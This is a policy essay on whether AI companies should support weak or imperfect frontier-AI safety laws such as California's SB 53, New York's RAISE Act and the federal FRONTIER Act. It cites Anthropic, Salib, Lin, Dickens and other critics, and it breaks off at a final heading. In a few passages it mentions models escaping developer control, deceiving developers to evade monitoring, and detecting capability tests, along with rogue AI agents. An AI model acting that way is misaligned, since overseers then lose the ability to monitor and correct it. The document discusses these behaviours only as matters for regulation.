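# Should AI developers back imperfect regulation when time is short?

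## The bills, and what it means for a company to back one

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, endorsed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations", but it backed the state bill because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." In the same statement, it listed what it thought the bill still lacked. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill three weeks later.

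Other AI companies have faced versions of this choice since 2024, as California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress took up bills on advanced AI. An imperfect law here means one that its own supporters think is too weak, too narrow or poorly drafted in places. A company can help such a law pass, hold out for a better one that may come late or never, or argue that any law would be premature. Whichever it chooses, the fair comparison is between the bill and the status quo, meaning the rules that stay in force if the bill fails. Before SB 53, the status quo consisted largely of promises. In July 2025 the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, pointed to voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for safety (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

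These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually define the group by the computing power used to train a model, and often by the developer's revenue as well. Computing power is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply.

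Most of the laws in this dispute are transparency laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents, but don't set a safety standard that a model must meet. A company could publish a report that its new model carries a grave risk and release it the same day without violating such a law, as long as its own published plan allowed the release. A binding safety rule is a requirement that the developer or the model must meet, such as a mandatory third-party audit, in which an outside body examines the developer's models or safety practices, or a government power to block a release.

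### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

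The act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover discrimination, job losses or a scam that a person runs with a chatbot's help.

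Every large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages these risks. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company judges a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risks from models it uses only in-house. The company decides how to address each topic. For instance, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the statute doesn't require it to hire any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its bill analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

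A large developer that breaks its own framework still breaks the law. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change, and nothing in the text prevents the new version from being laxer.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers' reports cover basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential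 summary of any risk assessment of models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public does not see the reports, because the act exempts them from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

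The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, a frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer with no risk-related duties has to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

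The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a company below the revenue threshold has duties under the act but faces no civil fine for neglecting them. For a company exactly at the threshold, one maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### Five bills from 2024 to 2026

SB 53 had a tougher predecessor, Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 carried larger penalties and required developers to take steps against downstream misuse of their models by others, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. SB 53, which dropped that requirement, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure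 Law* (2025).

New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's later briefing, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats all three state laws as versions of one template. Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so even this audit does not measure a model against a standard set by the state.

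Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. The NYU centre says negotiators removed an audit requirement under heavy influence from industry, while the Springfield Business Journal reports that the law still requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. The first account looks more likely, since *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers.

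The federal FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, goes further than any of the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It also contains preemption, which is when a federal law cancels or bars state laws on the same subject. Preemption can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The FRONTIER Act would be a ceiling for state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

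None of the AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a page of praise for the FRONTIER Act that quotes policy institutes, advocacy groups and would-be auditors, but no frontier developers.

| Bill | What it requires | Fate or status | Positions of large developers |
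|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Steps to prevent critical harms, including from misuse by others, with larger penalties than SB 53 | Passed the legislature; vetoed September 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic sought amendments, then gave qualified approval |
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI asked the governor to let federal or EU commitments count as compliance with state rules |
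| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety frameworks and incident reports on much the same template as SB 53 | Signed December 2025, later amended | OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support at signing while calling for a federal law |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The SB 53 template plus an annual third-party audit | Signed July 2026; in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Frameworks and audits for large developers, continuous outside assessment for the largest, emergency orders, preemption | Introduced July 2026; not on the House floor by mid-September | None among the supporters listed by Lori Trahan's office |

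The Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and Capitol News Illinois reported the two companies' support for SB 315. The most striking change in the last column is OpenAI's, from opposing a California bill in 2024 to supporting an Illinois bill with mandatory audits in 2026.

Trade associations do a lot of the industry's lobbying, which a list of company names leaves out. On SB 53, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. Three more associations, including the technology executives' group TechNet, took the position "oppose unless amended". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

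### Degrees of backing

Here, backing a bill means any public or private act that helps it pass. The weakest form is neutrality. Legislative analyses name a bill's supporters and opponents, so a company that withdraws its objection is no longer listed as an opponent but isn't listed as a supporter either. Few outsiders notice the change, which can suit a company that wants the law but doesn't want to quarrel with the rest of its industry.

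A company that takes a "support if amended" position offers to back a bill if legislators make certain changes. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 in July 2024, in a letter that set out the changes it wanted. After legislators made some of them, it wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. The second letter helped the bill but fell short of an endorsement. TechNet's "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53 was a similar offer to drop its opposition if the bill was changed.

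An endorsement tells legislators and the governor that the company wants the bill to become law. Its effect depends on timing. The last major amendments to SB 53 date from 5 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, and the Assembly committee heard it on 11 September. By then the endorsement could affect whether the bill passed, but hardly what was in it. A company that endorses earlier gives up a bargaining chip while the terms are still open. (This is only the public order of events. A company can promise its support privately, weeks before, in return for changes.)

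Drafting a bill involves a company more deeply than backing one, because the company then supplies the content of the law as well as a verdict on it. Some drafting is public, as when OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks for federal regulation eight days apart in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's framework and found that it specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions on which the rest depended. Anyone can criticize a public document this way, but when a company privately hands suggested text to a legislator's staff, outsiders have nothing to compare with the finished bill. Private drafting also makes it hardest to confirm or dispel suspicions of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern.

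Campaign money influences the people who write and vote on bills, so its effects can outlast any one bill. The clearest example among these five bills involves the RAISE Act. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Leading the Future, a political committee with AI industry donors, planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertising against the act's author, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress. Campaign money can also protect a bill's author. Legislators who have not yet taken a position see both kinds of spending, and may conclude from it how risky it would be to sponsor the next bill.

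### The ways a law can be imperfect

Supporters of these bills often acknowledge their flaws. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" and added that Congress needed a bill that could pass (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But "imperfect" can refer to several different complaints, and a company deciding whether to back a bill has reason to consider them separately.

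A law is too weak when it covers the right companies but demands too little of them. Anthropic made this complaint about SB 53 when it argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. The lack of an audit requirement and the $1 million cap on fines are weaknesses of the same kind. A weak law can still leave the public better off than the status quo, and legislators can add to it later. Much of the disagreement over early endorsement depends on whether they do, which is an empirical question.

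A law can be too narrow in who and what it covers. Anthropic accepted SB 53's computing threshold as a starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, a fixed threshold will cover fewer of the dangerous ones. The California Legislature partly addressed this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules themselves.

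Bad drafting can spoil a rule even when everyone agrees with its aim. TechNet's objection to the Illinois audits was, at least on its face, of this type. Capitol News Illinois quotes the group's representative as saying that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because they had no national standards or certifications to apply. SB 53 has a small drafting flaw too, in that its two definitions of a critical safety incident do not match. A theft of model weights that leads to property damage counts under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting chapter. An employee could therefore be managing the risk of an event that the whistleblower rules treat as critical but that the company has no duty to report.

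Supporters may like nearly everything in a bill and still hesitate because one clause takes away something they already have. Preemption of state laws is the standard example. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the FRONTIER Act on Trahan's page, asked for a similar change so that state laws would not lapse until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If state laws lapsed the day the bill passed and the federal rules came late, developers would temporarily face weaker rules than they do now.

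## The case for supporting an incomplete law early

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has made the fullest case for backing a modest law now and asking for a stronger one later. Two academics, Herbert Lin of Stanford and Peter Salib of the University of Houston, have argued much the same about particular state bills. Taken together, their reasoning comes to five premises:

1. AI capabilities advance faster than legislatures act, so a law that takes years to perfect may arrive after the harm it was meant to prevent.
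2. Nobody can yet write the ideal law, because methods for testing and controlling models keep changing, and nobody has the votes to pass it.
3. A law that makes developers disclose their plans, tests and accidents produces the evidence that legislators need for better rules.
4. A company can drop a voluntary safety practice when it becomes costly, but it cannot drop a legal duty.
5. Opponents of a flawed law have a reason to help repair it once it is in force. If it fails, they have a reason to do nothing.

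If all five premises are true, a developer that takes catastrophic risk seriously should help pass any bill that clearly improves on the status quo, even if it would have written the bill differently. Nobody in the debate defends the list in exactly this form. Most of the premises come from Anthropic, and the fifth comes from Lin.

### Why not wait for a better law

In August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047. In it, the company warned that serious misuse of AI, in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, might be as little as one to three years away, and doubted that Congress would act in time (Anthropic, 2024). Two months later, in *The case for targeted regulation*, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months. Its evidence included results on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems. One Anthropic model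 solved about 2 per cent of them in October 2023, and a later one solved 49 per cent in October 2024.

This prediction held up, though a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to predict fast progress. In April 2026, eighteen months after that post, Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety. The Mythos episode appears in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills by the Washington think tank CSIS.

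The same speed makes detailed rules hard to write. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei drew on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk. He wrote that if a developer sets a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant requirements will probably take up 95 per cent of the compliance work (an illustrative figure) and the list will probably omit some of the biggest dangers. A company can rewrite its own policy when it finds such a mistake, but a legislature has to pass another bill.

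A transparency law avoids part of this problem because legislators can require developers to publish the tests they run without knowing which tests are the right ones. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presented disclosure as an interim step that could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build an evidence base without halting the technology's development. It is unclear whether the evidence has been useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it was still too early in February 2026 to assess the effect of such laws.

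Independent support for early action came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened in the month he vetoed SB 1047. It recommended disclosure, incident reporting and other policies that generate evidence, and warned that the opportunity to legislate might not last. One of its examples is the early internet. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student but did not reform the network's security, and by the time the internet had become commercial it was too late to secure its foundations. This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for starting with disclosure, since the internet needed a more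 secure design and publishing its flaws would not have provided one.

### Turning promises into duties

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying it had learned from SB 1047. It praised the new bill for requiring disclosure instead of the old bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Amodei told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the core idea of SB 1047 was good, but that its precise tests would quickly have become outdated. He also thought SB 53 could go further.

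Anthropic's main reason for supporting the bill was competition. The bill would require things that Anthropic and several rivals already did voluntarily. Anthropic argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with one another. The bill would require them all to disclose. Anthropic had already pointed out in March 2025 that frontier companies were not required to have a safety policy, even one of their own choosing, and that not all of them published one or documented their tests.

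Anthropic also thought that waiting would lead to a worse law. In its October 2024 post, it predicted that delay could end in "knee-jerk regulation", which would hamper progress and still fail to prevent the risks. On this view, legislators who pass nothing now will write their first AI law in a hurry after a disaster. Supporting the bill required little sacrifice from Anthropic, which was already publishing most of what the bill demanded. Its reasons may still be right, but the endorsement is weaker evidence of what the company would accept if a law required a real sacrifice.

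In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would keep developers' safety commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later it dropped a central voluntary commitment of its own. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February 2026 version removed that promise. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

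The episode supports the fourth premise, that voluntary promises are fragile, but it also shows how little SB 53 does to secure them. Anthropic had made the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document separate from the framework it published to comply with the act. Moving the commitment into that framework would not have made it permanent, because a company may revise its framework if it publishes and justifies the change (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer can therefore drop a practice from its framework under SB 53, but it must disclose the change and keep publishing a framework.

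### Two arguments from outside the industry

Lin, a security researcher, wrote *California’s AI safety bill is under fire* in September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. He accepted that some of the companies' objections had merit and would probably require further amendments, but he still wanted Newsom to sign. A veto, he argued, would give companies that preferred no regulation what they wanted, leaving them little reason to work on a replacement. If Newsom signed, he thought these companies would negotiate in good faith to fix the law, because they would have to live with its defects until they did.

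Newsom vetoed the bill, and what followed only partly fits Lin's forecast. The veto preserved the status quo for only a year, until Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener wrote to match the expert group's findings. CSIS judged the new law much lighter than SB 1047, so the old bill's opponents gained a year without a law and then a milder one. Nobody can know whether they would have helped repair SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it. Opponents of a law in force can also try to get rid of it, as the Trump administration did in December 2025 with an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

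Lin was also advising a governor, who could only sign or veto a finished text. His argument applies best to a bill's final days, which is when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and less well to a company deciding months earlier, when the terms can still be changed.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) addressed the objection that AI safety is a matter for Congress. Salib, a law professor who describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general, was replying to Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who agreed that AI could cause mass casualties but opposed SB 1047 or the RAISE Act and wanted a uniform federal regime. They complained of vague terms, state enforcers with too few resources and burdens on small firms. Salib answered that such complaints apply to almost any law, and that these two bills handled them better than most. Both applied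 only to companies spending more than $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and capped the penalties.

Salib also thought it was too early to worry about a patchwork of state laws. The first state law on catastrophic AI risk has no other state law to conflict with. Later states could copy it, and if they wrote conflicting laws, Congress could still preempt them. Blocking state laws first would leave no rules at all, since the Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation and the ban then before Congress would have lasted ten years. He concluded that it makes sense to reject a bill only if you can describe a better one and have reason to believe that legislators will offer it.

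His forecasts have mostly been accurate so far. Congress dropped the ten-year ban. In late November 2026, seventeen months after his article, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January. New York and Illinois built on the same template as California, though the laws are not identical. For example, CSIS lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports under the RAISE Act, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. A developer that had refused in 2025 to support anything but a federal law would still be waiting for one.

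### Knowing when to move from disclosure to binding rules

Amodei's June 2026 essay explains how a first law is supposed to lead to a second. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, and most policymakers saw no need to intervene. Even if a legislature had been willing to pass detailed rules, they would probably have missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore chose transparency, hoping that disclosure would reveal the risks as they emerged and that legislators could then write binding rules to address the worst of them. Amodei conceded that such measures were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible.

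By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for the next stage, mainly because of what Mythos had shown about cyberattacks. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outside bodies would have to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic turned them into a legislative proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, and Amodei added demands in November.

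He also did not want to go straight to the strictest rules. If AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, he wrote, governments may need tougher measures, but they should not adopt them before the evidence supports them. The strategy depends on someone noticing in time, at each stage, that the next stage is needed.

Anthropic's own record suggests that it is difficult to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was a small-scale staged strategy, with stricter safeguards to follow when a model reached a set level of capability. Reviewing the policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the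 risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it mostly did not. Legislators reading published summaries will find it even harder to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold than a developer with full access to the model.

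Legislation also takes time after the danger becomes clear. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. If legislators wait for firm evidence before they begin, binding rules will probably take effect a year or two after the evidence arrives. In August 2024, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse might come in one to three years and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three. If the misuse had come at the early end of its range and the rules at the late end, the public would have had two years with little protection beyond disclosure.

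In his essay, Amodei judged that the early actions of policymakers and rival companies were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. By that estimate, the measures of mid-2026 were right for mid-2025 at the latest, and work on something stronger should have been under way by then. Yet in July 2025 Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The two positions are partly compatible, since a law can require outside testing without specifying the tests. Amodei had named third-party auditors in his 2024 letter as one way to keep regulation adaptable, which makes it harder to explain why audits had to wait for a second stage.

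One remedy would be to write the next stage into the first law, so that stricter duties begin automatically when models reach a certain level. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with risk. Automatic duties would depend on the same ambiguous thresholds, but when Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A statute could do the same by starting the stricter duties once a developer can no longer show that its model is below the threshold. SB 53 has no such trigger, so the move to binding rules depends on the legislature passing another bill.

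### Whether urgency counts against a weak law

If serious harm could come within a few years, a law that only requires disclosure may be the only one in force when it does. SB 53 would then have to prevent the harm on its own, but Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that the act does not forbid a company from deploying a model that fails the company's own safety tests. Anthropic made a similar criticism of disclosure in its 2024 letter, before SB 53 existed. It said that adding harder incentives to transparency, such as stronger liability, was essential because companies could otherwise declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 requires companies to follow the practices they declare, but they can still declare weak ones.

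The best reply extends Salib's test. A short timeline makes a weak law less satisfactory, but it also makes a stronger law less likely to arrive before the harm does, and having no law in the meantime more dangerous. Urgency therefore favours a strong bill over a weak one only when the strong bill can pass in time. The record up to June 2026 gives this some support. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals made little progress while more modest ones became law. A company can also back a modest bill and keep asking for more. Anthropic listed the gaps in SB 53 on the day it endorsed the bill, and nine months later it called for powers to block releases.

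This reply is convincing when the alternative is no law, or a federal law that nobody has the votes to pass, but less so when legislators are considering a stronger version of the same bill. From July 2025, according to CSIS, SB 53 contained a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but legislators removed it from the final text. Salib's test favoured support by the time Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, but it might have favoured holding out in August if the company's support could have helped to keep the requirement in.

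The case for backing a weak law early also depends on whether it leaves room for a stronger one. The history of tobacco regulation, which Bommasani and colleagues also examine, shows the risk. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The federal rules then preempted states' attempts to do more. SB 53 leaves other states free to go further, and Illinois has done so by requiring audits. A weak federal law that barred such additions would not leave that room, however urgent the need for a law. Even a bill that leaves states free can make a stronger bill harder to pass, if the campaign for it uses up sponsors, votes and public attention that the stronger bill would need.

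## The case for holding out for stronger rules

A developer can also treat short timelines as a reason to withhold support from a weak law. Suppose a company believes that models built in the next few years could help someone kill thousands of people, and expects legislators to pass only one serious AI law in that time. If that law requires only disclosure, legislators will have used their one chance on a law that cannot stop a dangerous release. The company would then do better to state the minimum it will accept, such as mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model, and refuse to endorse anything weaker.

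Most people who want AI developers to hold out for stronger rules work outside the companies. Some of their arguments are against weak laws in general, while others are only against a company endorsing one.

### Making the industry look regulated

In June 2025, while Congress was considering the ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei published an article in the New York Times calling for mandatory disclosure by AI companies. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) responded in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, published while they were at the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much tighter control of the industry. They welcomed a prominent industry voice against the ban but saw a danger in his proposal. The Trump administration was arguing that regulation could make the US lose a race with China, and OpenAI had proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary.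 Compared with those positions, they wrote, mandatory disclosure looked like "the reasonable middle ground". They feared that Congress would adopt it, bar the states from doing more and leave the companies to carry on as before.

A weak law can protect a company's reputation. When a model causes harm and no law applies, the company has to defend what it did. Under a transparency law, it can say that it complied, even if the law only required it to follow a plan it wrote itself. Stanford Law School's commentary on SB 53 similarly argues that such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have made the reactor look supervised.

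Brennan and her colleagues take their precedent from Washington State. In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged lawmakers to regulate facial recognition before competition caused a "race to the bottom". Two months later the company was fighting a bipartisan bill in Washington, its home state, as Tom Simonite reported in *Microsoft Wants Rules for Facial Recognition* (2019). The bill would have barred state and local agencies from using the technology until, among other conditions, the attorney general certified that it was equally accurate for people of different races. Microsoft instead supported SB 6280, which let agencies use facial recognition under certain rules. The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, backed two bills for a moratorium and warned that the rules the companies favoured "threaten to legitimize" the technology's spread. Governor Jay Inslee signed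 SB 6280 in March 2020, and Microsoft called it a significant breakthrough in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*.

Brennan and colleagues say Washington State's Microsoft-backed facial recognition law prescribed "optional audits", which understates what it required. Agencies had to produce accountability reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's 2020 briefing on the law, and they needed a warrant for many uses, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the law, for roughly the opposite reasons to the ACLU (Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*), so they presumably expected it to restrict them. The precedent is better evidence about Microsoft than about the law, since it shows that the company wanted regulation but also worked against a stricter version.

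According to the article's subtitle, weak regulation "is as Bad as None", but Brennan and her colleagues make a weaker claim in the article itself. They call disclosure necessary and urgent, and they mainly fear a federal disclosure law that also stops the states from adding to it. SB 53 doesn't limit other states' laws, though it does stop California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Companies can also look responsible without any law, by making voluntary promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published plan also breaks the law, which gives critics stronger grounds for criticism than a broken promise would.

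Some theoretical work suggests that a weak rule can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak minimum standard that falls mainly on the second company can make the final product less safe. SB 53 puts its duties on the company that trains the AI system and sets no minimum standard, so this result doesn't apply to it.

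### What advocates could be doing instead

Campaigning for a weak law takes time that advocates could spend on a strong one. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) weighs this trade-off. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, which goes far beyond any bill described so far. He asks how much the risk of human extinction falls under lighter rules in the meantime.

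He answers that weak rules reduce it a little, mostly indirectly. They could give governments some of the tools a ban would need, such as a way of knowing who can build advanced AI. They could also reveal alarming behaviour while there is still time to respond, and make politicians more comfortable with stronger rules.

Dickens then rates the common proposals. He thinks export controls on advanced chips and whistleblower protection have almost no downside, though he expects whistleblower protection to have only a small effect. Mandatory publication of safety frameworks is "only a minor win", because most frontier companies already publish one. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks might help, or it might lead them to write frameworks that commit them to nothing. Incident reporting helps only if an incident occurs before the catastrophe and someone notices it. Tests for dangerous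 capabilities would inform policymakers, but they don't work when a model detects the test. SB 53 consists largely of published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so by these ratings it is worth having but would do little against the worst outcomes.

Dickens concludes that weak regulations are good and strong ones "a lot better". Where he can influence what advocates do next, he would rather they push for strong ones, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction on their own and there may not be much time left. He describes the arguments for his view as "far from definitive" and has some sympathy for people who put weak rules first.

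He also concedes that his public support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act doesn't crowd out a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. A group that spends most of its time on strong measures can therefore put out a statement of support without giving up much, and many groups did. He says this could muddle a group's message, because people who have heard it demand a worldwide halt may wonder why it is now asking for transparency reports. He expects to lose only a few of them.

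The concession covers statements, which take little effort, but not sponsoring a bill, which can occupy a small organisation for most of a legislative session. Some of that work is still useful in the next campaign, because a group that has got one bill passed knows which legislators will listen, which objections to expect and which compromises it regrets. An advocate who waits for the right bill has to learn all this while the important vote is under way.

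A large AI company can afford to lobby for two bills at once, so the main constraint is legislators' time. If a company asks a friendly senator to spend the session on disclosure, the senator has less time and goodwill left for a bill on audits.

### Whether legislators come back to the subject

Legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with AI. Dickens calls this "regulation fatigue" and imagines them asking why they need more rules when they already have some. They also have less incentive to sponsor a second AI safety law, since they would have to fight the same companies after the first law's sponsor got most of the credit. Opponents can make the reasonable-sounding request to wait and see how the first law works. In California that could take a while, since the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

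Dickens looked for evidence on whether small laws lead to larger ones and found it inconclusive. Even without that evidence, there are two good replies to the fatigue argument. First, fatigue should mostly affect the legislature that has acted. Legislators in Illinois, for example, added audits ten months after California's law. Second, failure can cause fatigue too. A sponsor who loses a fight over a strong bill may return with a milder one, as Wiener did after the veto of SB 1047, or may not return at all.

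Both replies are weaker when the law is federal. If Congress passes a disclosure law that overrides state laws and then loses interest, state legislatures can't pass stronger rules in its place.

A company gains most from holding out when public demand for regulation is rising, because next year's bill is then likely to be stronger than this year's. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought this was true in October 2026. A summer of incidents with rogue AI agents had made AI safety a far more prominent issue than when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. He argued that federal bills should be getting stronger, and that a weak one could close off the opportunity. A bill worth backing in June might therefore not be worth backing by October. But nobody knows how long such an opportunity will last. Six weeks later AI legislation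 had largely stalled, although the coming change of control in Congress might revive it.

### What an endorsement tells legislators

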